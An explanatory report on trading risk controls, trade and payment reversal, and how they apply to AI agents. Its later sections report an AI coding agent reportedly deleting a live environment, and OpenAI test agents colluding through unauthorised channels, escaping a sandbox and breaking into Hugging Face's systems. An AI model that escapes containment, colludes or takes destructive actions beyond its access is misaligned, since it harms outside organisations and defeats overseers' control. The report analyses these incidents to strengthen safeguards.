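The SEC proposed its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, before the flash crash and adopted it in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so under the broker's identifier. Some brokers had let customers' orders reach the exchange unchecked, a practice traders called "naked" access. A broker's system must now reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the firm's own capital limit. It must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2.

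*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, is more specific about the checks that firms using trading programs must have.

| Check | What the firm's system must do | A fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | Block orders of uncommonly large value or volume | Three extra zeros in a quantity |
| Price collar | Block or cancel orders outside set price limits | An offer to sell a sound share for a penny |
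| Message limit | Prevent an excessive number of new, changed or cancelled orders | A program that keeps placing and cancelling one order |
| Execution throttle | Switch off a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated employee restarts it | A program that keeps buying after it has bought enough |
| Credit and risk limits | Block orders that would exceed the firm's risk thresholds | Many small orders that add up to a large commitment |
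| Kill function | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | A fault that the other checks missed |

Firms that clear trades for others must also set position limits, which cap how much each client can hold. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires trading venues to apply price collars and limit the value and volume of orders.

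A broker has to count an order towards the exposure limit when it sends the order, because waiting until the order trades could be too late. If a customer has a total limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 on each. If the customer then uses little of the limit on one exchange, the broker cannot raise the limit on another unless it has a check that covers all five together.

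The SEC lets brokers count unfilled orders at less than their full value if a sound model shows that only some will trade. This makes the check depend on a forecast again. Suppose 5% of a trader's orders normally fill, so the broker allows $20 million of orders against a limit of $1 million. If all of them fill in a sudden crash, the trader's commitment is 20 times the limit.

### Why traders may not control their own limits

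The American rule requires the broker to keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC had learned that some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own checks. A customer has a reason to want a loose limit, since the customer keeps the profit from a large trade, while the broker may have to cover a loss the customer cannot pay. A limit inside the customer's trading program could also fail because of the same fault it is meant to contain.

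As an exception, SEC staff allow a broker to hand certain regulatory checks to a client, according to the National Law Review, but only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run the checks, and is not trading for its own account. Under the European rule, a client's orders must pass through the provider's checks even if the client has its own checks, and only the provider may change the limits.

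When a firm trades with its own money, no outside broker checks its orders before they reach the exchange, so the firm must separate trading from checking internally. The European Commission requires both the trader and risk staff who do not answer to the trader to monitor trading. The firm may send an order that its checks have blocked only if the risk staff verify the exception and a designated person authorises it for that trade alone.

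### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an order router ran out of control at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. An order router is a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

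Knight had just installed new code on the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. On that server, a signal meant to start the new code started an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares.

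In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares. The exchanges refused to cancel most of the trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight checked orders before they entered its router, but lacked a check between the router and the market to compare the orders sent with the orders received. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the router within about a second. Instead, staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

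Knight's staff also missed a chance to prevent the failure. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on the emails. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and those servers began to malfunction too. An exposure limit would have worked without anyone having to find the cause.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the real market. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether it could stop mistaken orders from other causes. It paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

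### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index, instead of the box for their value. This created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion. A price feed had failed, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed a total of −58,000,000. The trader continued because they had expected to see that number.

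A window then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. Most were soft warnings, which the trader overrode all at once. Hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the orders. The next window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Later checks stopped or suspended most of these orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

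| Condition of the check | What happened at Citigroup |
|---|---|
| Absent | London had no hard block on the total value of a group of orders, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013 |
| Soft | A warning about totals above $100 million could be overridden, and it gave no total because market data was missing |
| Too loose | Citigroup had raised the price movement that suspends an order from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and never reviewed it |
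| Ignored | A desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders |

London's hard limit of $2 billion applied to each stock separately, so it could have let through as much as $698 billion across 349 stocks. The soft warning allowed the trader to continue when the system could not calculate the total. A safer check would reject any order that it lacks the data to assess.

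Citigroup's trading program spread the sale over the day to get a better price. This slowed the damage enough for the trader to notice the mistake, whereas Knight's router sent its orders in rapid succession. Citigroup later added a hard block in London on orders above $4 billion. It would have stopped the whole $444 billion order, but would still allow a mistaken sale of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended to sell. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, separately fined it £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

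Both cases come from regulators' investigations of failures. Regulators do not investigate when a check rejects a mistyped order, so these cases cannot show how often such checks succeed.

### The same checks for AI agents

Most trading checks have an equivalent for AI agents that buy goods, send messages or change records.

| Trading check | Equivalent for an AI agent | Detail worth copying |
|---|---|---|
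| Exposure limit | Spending cap | Count payments the agent has promised as well as those it has made |
| Block on restricted securities | List of permitted tools and counterparties | Reject anything outside the list automatically |
| Message limit and execution throttle | Limit on requests and repeated actions | Keep the agent off until a named person restarts it |
| Limits set before a program's first use | Narrow permissions that expire | Limit the number of services the agent can use as well as the amount it can spend |
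| Authorised exceptions | Human approval for irreversible acts | Approve one act at a time |

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes such limits for banks. The design rules out prohibited acts. An agent can do anything else within its current authority without asking, but needs approval for acts that exceed it. For example, a purchasing agent might buy from approved suppliers for up to $500, need approval above that, and have no means of paying anyone else. A human would have to approve any increase in authority, and the increase would have a time limit. The researchers work for the bank Santander but do not claim that it uses the design.

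An agent can exceed its own limit by delegating work. If an agent with a $1,000 cap creates five helpers and each gets a new $1,000 cap, the group can spend $6,000. One solution, based on the SEC's treatment of five exchanges, is to make the helpers' caps add up to no more than the original $1,000. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also warn that a chain of individually permitted actions can have an unauthorised result. Suppose one agent may add suppliers to the approved list and another may pay any supplier on it. Together they can pay a stranger, which neither could do alone.

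Official guidance favours similar controls. According to de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, a framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator and an initiative by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology both emphasise limiting agents' autonomy and monitoring them while they run. Banks appear to lag behind this guidance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols for AI models.

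Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. Seven had published code, but none of those seven used code outside the model to enforce a position limit or a stop-loss, a rule that limits losses on a holding. None of them had code to execute orders either, so a broker could still add limits before using the designs with real money. But somebody would have to add them, and people do copy academic designs. The most popular one has over 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

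A limit written into the model's instructions is weaker than one in the payment system, because false news or a malicious message might cause the model to ignore it. The model may also apply the limit too late. One of the designs takes over 240 seconds to make each decision, so a stop-loss that waited for the model could come four minutes late.

### When every agent stays within its limit

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a cap of $1,000, and each commits the full amount, choosing at random whether to buy or sell. Most purchases and sales cancel out. The typical net position, measured by the standard deviation, is $1,000 × √10,000, or $100,000. If all the agents make the same choice, the net position is $10 million, even though every agent is still within its cap.

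The agents do not need to be identical for this to matter. With N agents, a cap of *c* each and a correlation ρ between any two agents' choices, the typical net position is:

c × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

| How often two agents make the same choice | Correlation ρ | Typical net position |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | $100,000 |
| 50.5% | 0.01 | $1.0 million |
| 55% | 0.1 | $3.2 million |
| 100% | 1 | $10 million |

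Increasing agreement among agents by half a percentage point makes the typical position ten times larger. Testing a few agents would probably not reveal such a small tendency to agree. Only trials of many agents together can show how alike they are in practice, and the results may change when the agents' models change.

Individual caps still provide a guarantee, since 10,000 agents with $1,000 each cannot commit more than $10 million. But to keep the group's net position within $100,000, a regulator would have to cap each agent at $10, which is too little for most purposes. A marketplace could instead cap the group. Once purchases exceeded sales by $100,000, it would reject further purchases but continue to accept sales. This would work only if all the agents' orders went through that marketplace, and the group's cap could have a magnet effect.

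Wang and Saxena tested the effect of missing limits in a simulated market whose agents copied decisions made by three language models. One fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its whole holding at once. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash. American price bands did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with the headline. The simulation shows how obedient agents could crash a market, but not how likely this is in a real one.

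De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe a case in which programs discriminate even though they comply with each local check. They simulated 200 programs that assess loan applicants from two equally creditworthy groups. One group has short credit histories, so the programs' estimates for it are less certain, and each program lowers an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated score of 0.60, with uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65. A program that subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty gives them 0.51 and 0.405. If the pass mark is 0.45, only the first applicant gets a loan.

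The check on each program tests only whether the program treats applicants with the same final score alike, and every program passed. But as the programs grew more cautious in response to shared losses, the gap between the groups' approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points. A supervisor held the gap at 5.2 points by monitoring it across all the programs and reducing the authority of some when it grew.

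The gap grew largely because the researchers had set the programs to become more cautious over time. They also gave the supervisor perfect knowledge of the gap. A single program would treat the two groups unequally in the same way, so the failure comes partly from checking the wrong thing. In the buying and selling example, by contrast, each agent's position is harmless on its own.

### Capping harms that are not in money

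A spending cap would not have limited the discrimination, because refusing a loan costs the lender nothing at that moment. The 5-point ceiling limits the approval gap instead of spending, but nobody can apply it to a single application because a gap exists only across many decisions. The supervisor can restrict the programs only after the gap appears, so some applicants suffer before it acts.

Other harms are easier to count before the agent acts. A deployer can limit how many records an agent deletes in a day, how many people it contacts or how many files it reads. These limits work best when each act does roughly the same harm. A limit of 100 emails a day greatly reduces spam but does little to protect a trade secret, because an agent could reveal it in one email.

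The deployer can require approval for irreversible actions or withhold the ability to take them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that low risk elsewhere should never offset an agent's power to take irreversible action, as it could if a bank averaged all the agent's risks into one score. Approving actions takes people's attention, so withholding an ability is better where the agent does not need it. An agent that books hospital appointments, for example, can do its job without being able to delete patients' medical records.

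## Cancelling trades, reversing payments and undoing what agents did

Some harmful actions will get past every limit, and people then have to undo them. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10. If the supplier has not acted on the order yet, both companies can do a rollback, which returns their records to their state before the order. Once the chairs have arrived, the buyer can send 90 of them back. This is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that nobody can erase. The buyer still pays for delivery both ways. If the supplier turned away another customer to fill the order, the buyer can pay damages, which move the loss from the supplier to the buyer without removing it.

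Finality is the point after which nobody can revoke a trade or payment. After a payment is final, the sender can get the money back only if the recipient agrees to return it or a court orders its return.

### When American exchanges cancel trades

American exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was "clearly erroneous". A member firm, usually a broker, normally has 30 minutes after the trade to ask for a review. It has to state the time, price and size of the trade, whether it bought or sold, and why it believes the price was a mistake. The exchange then notifies the other firm in the trade of the request, generally within another 30 minutes. An exchange can also start a review itself.

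The reviewers compare the trade with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before it. Most of the thresholds below come from FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, and the last comes from a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) filing in the Federal Register (2010).

| Situation during normal hours | Minimum distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
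| Share at $25 or less | 10% |
| Share above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Share above $50 | 3% |
| Event affecting 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% |
| Event affecting 20 or more securities | 30% |

If a share last traded at $20, a sale at $17.90 is 10.5% lower and qualifies for cancellation. In an event affecting 20 securities, the price would have to be $14 or lower, because a fall in many shares at once is more likely to reflect real news and cancelling so many trades would disrupt more people. Firms cannot appeal a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with an exchange.

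The exchanges did not have the 30% threshold on 6 May 2010, and they and FINRA agreed on that day's cut-off, 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, only after trading had closed. They voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. About 70% of the securities that had fallen by at least 60% were exchange-traded funds, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Many more trades at very low prices stood. If a share was worth $50 at 2:40, someone who sold it at $20 got it back, but someone who sold it at $20.10 lost $29.90.

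When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in August 2012, the exchanges applied the 30% threshold and cancelled trades in only six stocks. People who had traded with Knight at less extreme prices kept those trades, and Knight bore the losses from its mistake.

### The NYSE opening failure of January 2023

On 24 January 2023 NYSE failed to hold opening auctions, which set the day's first prices, for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) attributes the failure to a backup system that staff had left running overnight. The backup sent out empty quotes, which led the main system to treat the auctions as finished. At 1:48 a.m. staff shut down the backup and restarted the main system, which cleared the false records. But a separate data system had already stored the empty quotes, and it sent them back.

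When the market opened at 9:30, the first trades in some shares took place at prices far from those elsewhere. The day's price bands were then centred on these trades, so they halted trading in 84 securities instead of preventing the errors. NYSE announced at 9:48 that all its systems were operational, and discovered only at 10:09 that auctions had been missed. A firm that waited for an explanation would have missed the usual 30-minute deadline for asking to cancel the earliest trades.

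Goodkind's *New York Stock Exchange blames 'manual error' for trading glitch* reports that NYSE decided to cancel 4,341 trades in 251 securities. According to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE Says Certain Trades to Be Canceled After Glitch at Open* (2023), these trades were far from the reference price and took place before the price bands were set. Cancelling them did not repair all the losses, and NYSE also paid over $5.77 million to member firms that claimed for trading losses. It later agreed to pay a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

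### How cancellations can drive buyers away

Cancelling a trade helps a seller who sold too cheaply, but it takes the purchase away from the buyer, who may already have acted on it. Suppose a share was worth $50 at 2:40 p.m. on 6 May. A market maker buys 1,000 shares at $19 and resells them a moment later at $21, gaining $2,000. The exchange cancels the purchase because its price was 62% below the 2:40 price, but lets the resale stand because its price was only 58% below. The market maker now owes 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. If it buys them at $50, it loses $29,000 overall.

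With these figures, a market maker should refuse to buy if it thinks the chance of this outcome is above about 6.5%. If many market makers refuse, the price falls further and more trades reach the cancellation threshold.

Before resuming trading during the flash crash, firms considered, among other things, the risk that exchanges would cancel their trades, according to the regulators' findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues' *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) also concluded that unclear cancellation rules had made traders more uncertain, and that uncertain traders often withdraw. Neither source measures how many buyers left for this reason.

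Exchanges can publish the cancellation threshold beforehand, which reduces the uncertainty without requiring them to predict a crash. If buyers know it is 30%, they can bid 29% below the reference price and expect to keep what they buy. Some doubt remains, because in the largest events the exchanges still choose afterwards which period to review.

CME Group reports that it cancelled no share-index futures trades on 6 May. Its Stop Logic system paused trading when a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price outside a range CME had set in advance. But a firm that had bought shares and sold E-mini futures as a hedge could still have its share purchase cancelled and be left with only the futures. If the market then rose, the firm would lose money on the futures with no gain on the shares to offset it.

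### Who pays when a payment is reversed

Card payments are much easier to reverse than trades. A cardholder who did not receive the goods, or did not make the purchase, can ask their bank for a chargeback. The bank recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record. If the merchant loses, it usually loses both the payment and any goods it sent. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, its bank bears the loss, so merchants' banks have reason to watch merchants closely and hold back some of their money.

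Chargebacks do not cover bank transfers, and fraudsters often persuade people to make a transfer themselves. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who lose money this way, up to £85,000 per claim. This is closer to compensation than reversal, because the transfer usually remains final and the fraudster may still have the money. The firm that sent the money and the firm that opened the fraudster's account normally split the cost equally, so both have a reason to prevent fraud.

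Large-value systems such as Britain's CHAPS and America's Fedwire settle payments between banks one at a time, and each payment is final once it settles. Suppose bank A pays £100 million to bank B, which uses it to pay bank C. If A could then revoke its payment, B would have to find another £100 million or revoke its own payment to C. Banks would have to hold more money in reserve or wait before using what they received. Finality stops A's mistake from spreading to other banks, but A then has to ask for its money back.

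People can reverse a theft even on a system designed to be irreversible, if enough of them agree. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth over $50 million. The program's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the fund's ether to an account from which investors could withdraw it.

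This change, known as a fork, left everyone else's transactions in place. Although people often call it a rollback, it was closer to a compensating action that most of the network imposed on the attacker. The delay was essential because without it the attacker could have sold the ether, and the network would have had to take it from the buyers. A minority rejected the change and kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still held the stolen ether.

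| Form of reversal | Who can start it | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled trade | A member firm or the exchange | The trader who loses a favourable trade |
| Card chargeback | The cardholder | The merchant, or its bank if it cannot pay |
| British fraud reimbursement | The victim | The two payment firms |
| Return of a final large-value payment | The recipient | The sender, if the recipient refuses |
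| DAO fork | Most of the network | The attacker, and people who had relied on the ledger being permanent |

### Compensating transactions in software

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a way to reverse long tasks. A saga divides a task into steps, T₁, T₂ and so on, and gives each step a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and so on. If T₃ fails, the software runs C₂ and then C₁. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a travel program should cancel an airport transfer before cancelling the flight that the transfer was meant to meet.

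A compensation, such as cancelling a hotel booking, may not restore the starting point, since the hotel can still charge a fee. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is also a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. For example, a program that loses access to a hotel account after making a booking cannot use the account to cancel it.

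AI agents make compensation harder because they choose their steps as they go. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) therefore proposes software that finds the operation that offsets each action and the inputs it needs, such as a booking number. Correcting what an agent knows does not undo what it has changed in the world, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the two separately. For example, an operator who deletes a mistaken order from an agent's memory may still receive the goods.

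### Restorable, compensable and permanent actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agents' actions by how people could undo them. An action is restorable only if somebody has recorded the whole earlier state, the agent or its user has permission to restore that state, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Overwriting a database entry can meet these conditions. A purchase is usually compensable, because the buyer can get a refund at a known cost. Disclosing a trade secret is permanent, because deleting the message does not make its readers forget the secret.

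Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools that agents can use. The scheme also has classes for actions that have no effect and actions that are hard to recover from. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover from and 115 irreversible. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels. His sample included all 31 tools originally labelled restorable, but he rated only two of the sampled tools restorable.

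Whether an action can be undone can depend more on the circumstances than on the tool. In one test, Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text when it was in a plain text box, but Safari did not.

They also tested rollback when somebody had made a change after the agent did. In one test, an agent edited a file and a person then edited another paragraph. Restoring the original file removed the agent's mistake but also erased the person's work, in all four variants of the test. A method that compared the original file, the agent's version and the latest version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to decide. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also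 erased a row that somebody had added later. These were small tests with invented data, so they show ways that rollback can fail but not how often it does.

### Undo systems for agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Most proposals combine saved states with compensating actions. Chang and Geng's SagaLLM (2025) prepares the compensating actions before a task begins. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each group of actions, and a separate agent undoes the group if its severity score is too poor. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working memory and environment together, but keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it.

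When several agents share files or accounts, undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to every change a task makes, across all the systems it touches. An operator could then reverse the changes from one task and leave the rest. If an agent delegates part of the task, the helper would get its own identifier within the larger task's identifier.

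*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to hold back permanent actions. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately but holds the email until the whole booking is ready to become final. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order and discards the email.

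The researchers tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks in which they made 30% of tool calls fail. It completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicate or unfinished changes, while ordinary sagas and most other methods completed between 0% and 7%. But a simpler method that restored a saved checkpoint and replayed the task completed 16 of 30, so the test does not show that Atomix recovers better than checkpoints. Its advantage was with permanent actions. In another test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not be sent and released all 500 valid ones.

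This protection works only if somebody has labelled email as irreversible. Also, outsiders can see a reservation before Atomix cancels it, so a hotel might turn away another guest in the meantime. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats compensation as weaker than prevention for payments, messages and physical actions.

### The interruption attributed to Amazon's Kiro

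In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by The Decoder, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption to the system followed. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the incident.

Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company says no customers contacted it about it. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

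Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, but its explanation could be true even if Kiro made the deletion, because an agent can choose a harmful action after a person has given it too much access. Recreating a deleted environment can restore a service, but it cannot undo the outage users have already experienced. Amazon's new safeguards include a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, which could prevent a similar deletion.

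### When other agents have acted on a mistake

Suppose a shop's forecasting agent predicts sales of 10,000 lamps instead of 1,000, and other agents act on the figure. The costs in the table are invented.

| Time | What happens | How people could undo it | Cost of undoing this step | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent enters the forecast | Restore the correct figure | $0 | $0 |
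| 10:05 | The shop's purchasing agent orders 9,000 extra lamps at $10 each | Cancel for a 2% fee | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 10:20 | The supplier's agent buys $36,000 of materials | Resell them at a 10% loss | $3,600 | $5,400 |
| 11:00 | A delivery firm's agent turns down another job to carry the lamps | Pay for the lost job | $2,500 | $7,900 |
| 12:00 | The shop's marketing agent emails customers a $3 discount, and 2,000 accept | Honour the discount, since nobody can recall the email | $6,000 | $13,900 |

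At 10:02 the shop could fix the mistake at no cost. By noon, correcting the forecast would leave the order, the materials, the delivery and the discount in place. Restoring the shop's whole database to its 10:00 state would be worse, because it would also erase two hours of genuine sales. The supplier and the delivery firm did nothing wrong and have their own losses to recover, so the shop now needs their cooperation.

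The number of actions to reverse can also grow quickly. In the example, each action leads to only one more. If each led to three, there would be 1 action after the first step, 4 after the second, 13 after the third and 40 after the fourth. Suppose each reversal succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all succeed falls from 95% for one action to 81% for 4, 51% for 13 and 13% for 40.

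*NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services show their users how long they have to undo each action, and pass the earliest deadline back along the chain. Suppose the shop has a day to cancel its order, but the supplier can return its materials for a refund only until 11:00. The shop would then learn that it has until 11:00 to cancel before the supplier's costs become hard to recover. It could have someone check the forecast before then, and hold the discount email until the check was finished.

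## Sandbox trials and staged rollout

How hard it is to undo an agent's mistake depends largely on how many others have already acted on it. Developers can keep that number small by first trying a new system where it can reach few people, and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. A sandbox is a bounded setting for such trials. A staged rollout releases a system to growing shares of users, with a check before each step. Both rely on observing what the system did instead of forecasting what it will do, so they help only if the trial resembles later conditions. Such a trial is hard to arrange for interacting agents, because a small trial contains very few interactions between them.

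### Three kinds of sandbox

People use the word "sandbox" for three different arrangements.

| Kind | What it is | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A computing environment cut off from outside systems | What an agent tries to do when it cannot affect anyone | Real customers and real rivals |
| Regulatory | A regulator's permission to serve a limited number of real customers under supervision, often with some rules relaxed for a time | How those customers fare | Other firms' new systems |
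| Simulated | An artificial economy in which many agents trade or negotiate with invented money | How agents react to one another | Anything the designers did not build in |

A technical sandbox protects outsiders only while its isolation holds. In July 2026 the isolation of one such sandbox failed.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was evaluating several models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally.

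METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

Agents that cooperate are much harder to keep in a sandbox. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and the agents search independently, the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is about 70%. If that agent can tell the others, all of them can leave. Testing one agent at a time would make the same sandbox look far safer.

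The agents had begun to show this behaviour more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, did not investigate those months because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains. The account of the earlier warnings therefore depends mostly on OpenAI.

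OpenAI was also slow to notice the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report says the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its first statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure, meaning the models had pursued aims their developers did not intend. But developers run such tests partly to discover unintended aims, so isolation has to hold even when alignment fails. When a test also reduces the models' safeguards, isolation becomes the main barrier.

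The threshold for a halt is easier to choose in a sandbox than in a market. A market's threshold has to allow for ordinary price movements, but a fully isolated test should have no contact with the outside, so its operator can stop every agent at the first sign of contact and investigate afterwards. The alarm should run on separate equipment that the agents cannot reach. The operator can also keep groups small and give each group its own infrastructure, so that agents in one test cannot help those in another.

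### What regulatory sandboxes have measured

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. A firm applies to try a new product on a limited number of customers, and the regulator agrees the conditions and watches the results. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms entering the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable firms outside it, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%.

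These figures measure funding, not safety. Investors may give a firm more money because the regulator's acceptance is a sign of quality, or because the firm now understands the rules better. Neither reason shows that its customers suffered fewer losses. To measure safety, a regulator would have to compare customer complaints, losses or compensation at firms that had been through the sandbox with those at similar firms that had not.

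Comparing losses among sandbox customers and ordinary customers requires large groups. If 2% of ordinary customers suffer a loss and the sandbox halves this to 1%, researchers need about 2,300 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial small enough to limit the harm may therefore be too small to show that the product is safe. The regulator could combine results from many trials if it recorded losses the same way each time.

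The European Union's AI Act extends regulatory sandboxes to AI in general. A national authority agrees a plan with the developer, supervises the trial and can suspend it if serious risks appear. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines under the Act, but remain liable for damage to others. As adopted in 2024, the Act required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gives developers longer to test their systems before those duties apply. It is too early to judge whether the sandboxes prevent harm.

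A regulator that supervises each firm separately will miss failures that occur only when firms' systems interact. It could instead admit several firms to the same sandbox and have their agents trade with each other. The firms might object to revealing their methods to competitors, but the agents could trade through a marketplace that the regulator runs, without the firms seeing each other's code.

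### Simulations of investors

In a simulated economy, researchers can put many agents together without risking anyone's money and repeat the same crisis with one condition changed. Their results so far are mixed.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated withdrawals from an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to take a payment of 1 now or stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell 1.25 of its assets, which leaves less for those who stay. Each investor who stays receives:

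2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1, and W is the number of investors who withdraw. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody withdraws but only 0.79 when the other 29 active investors do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others choose, as it does whenever θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should withdraw, and above it everyone should stay.

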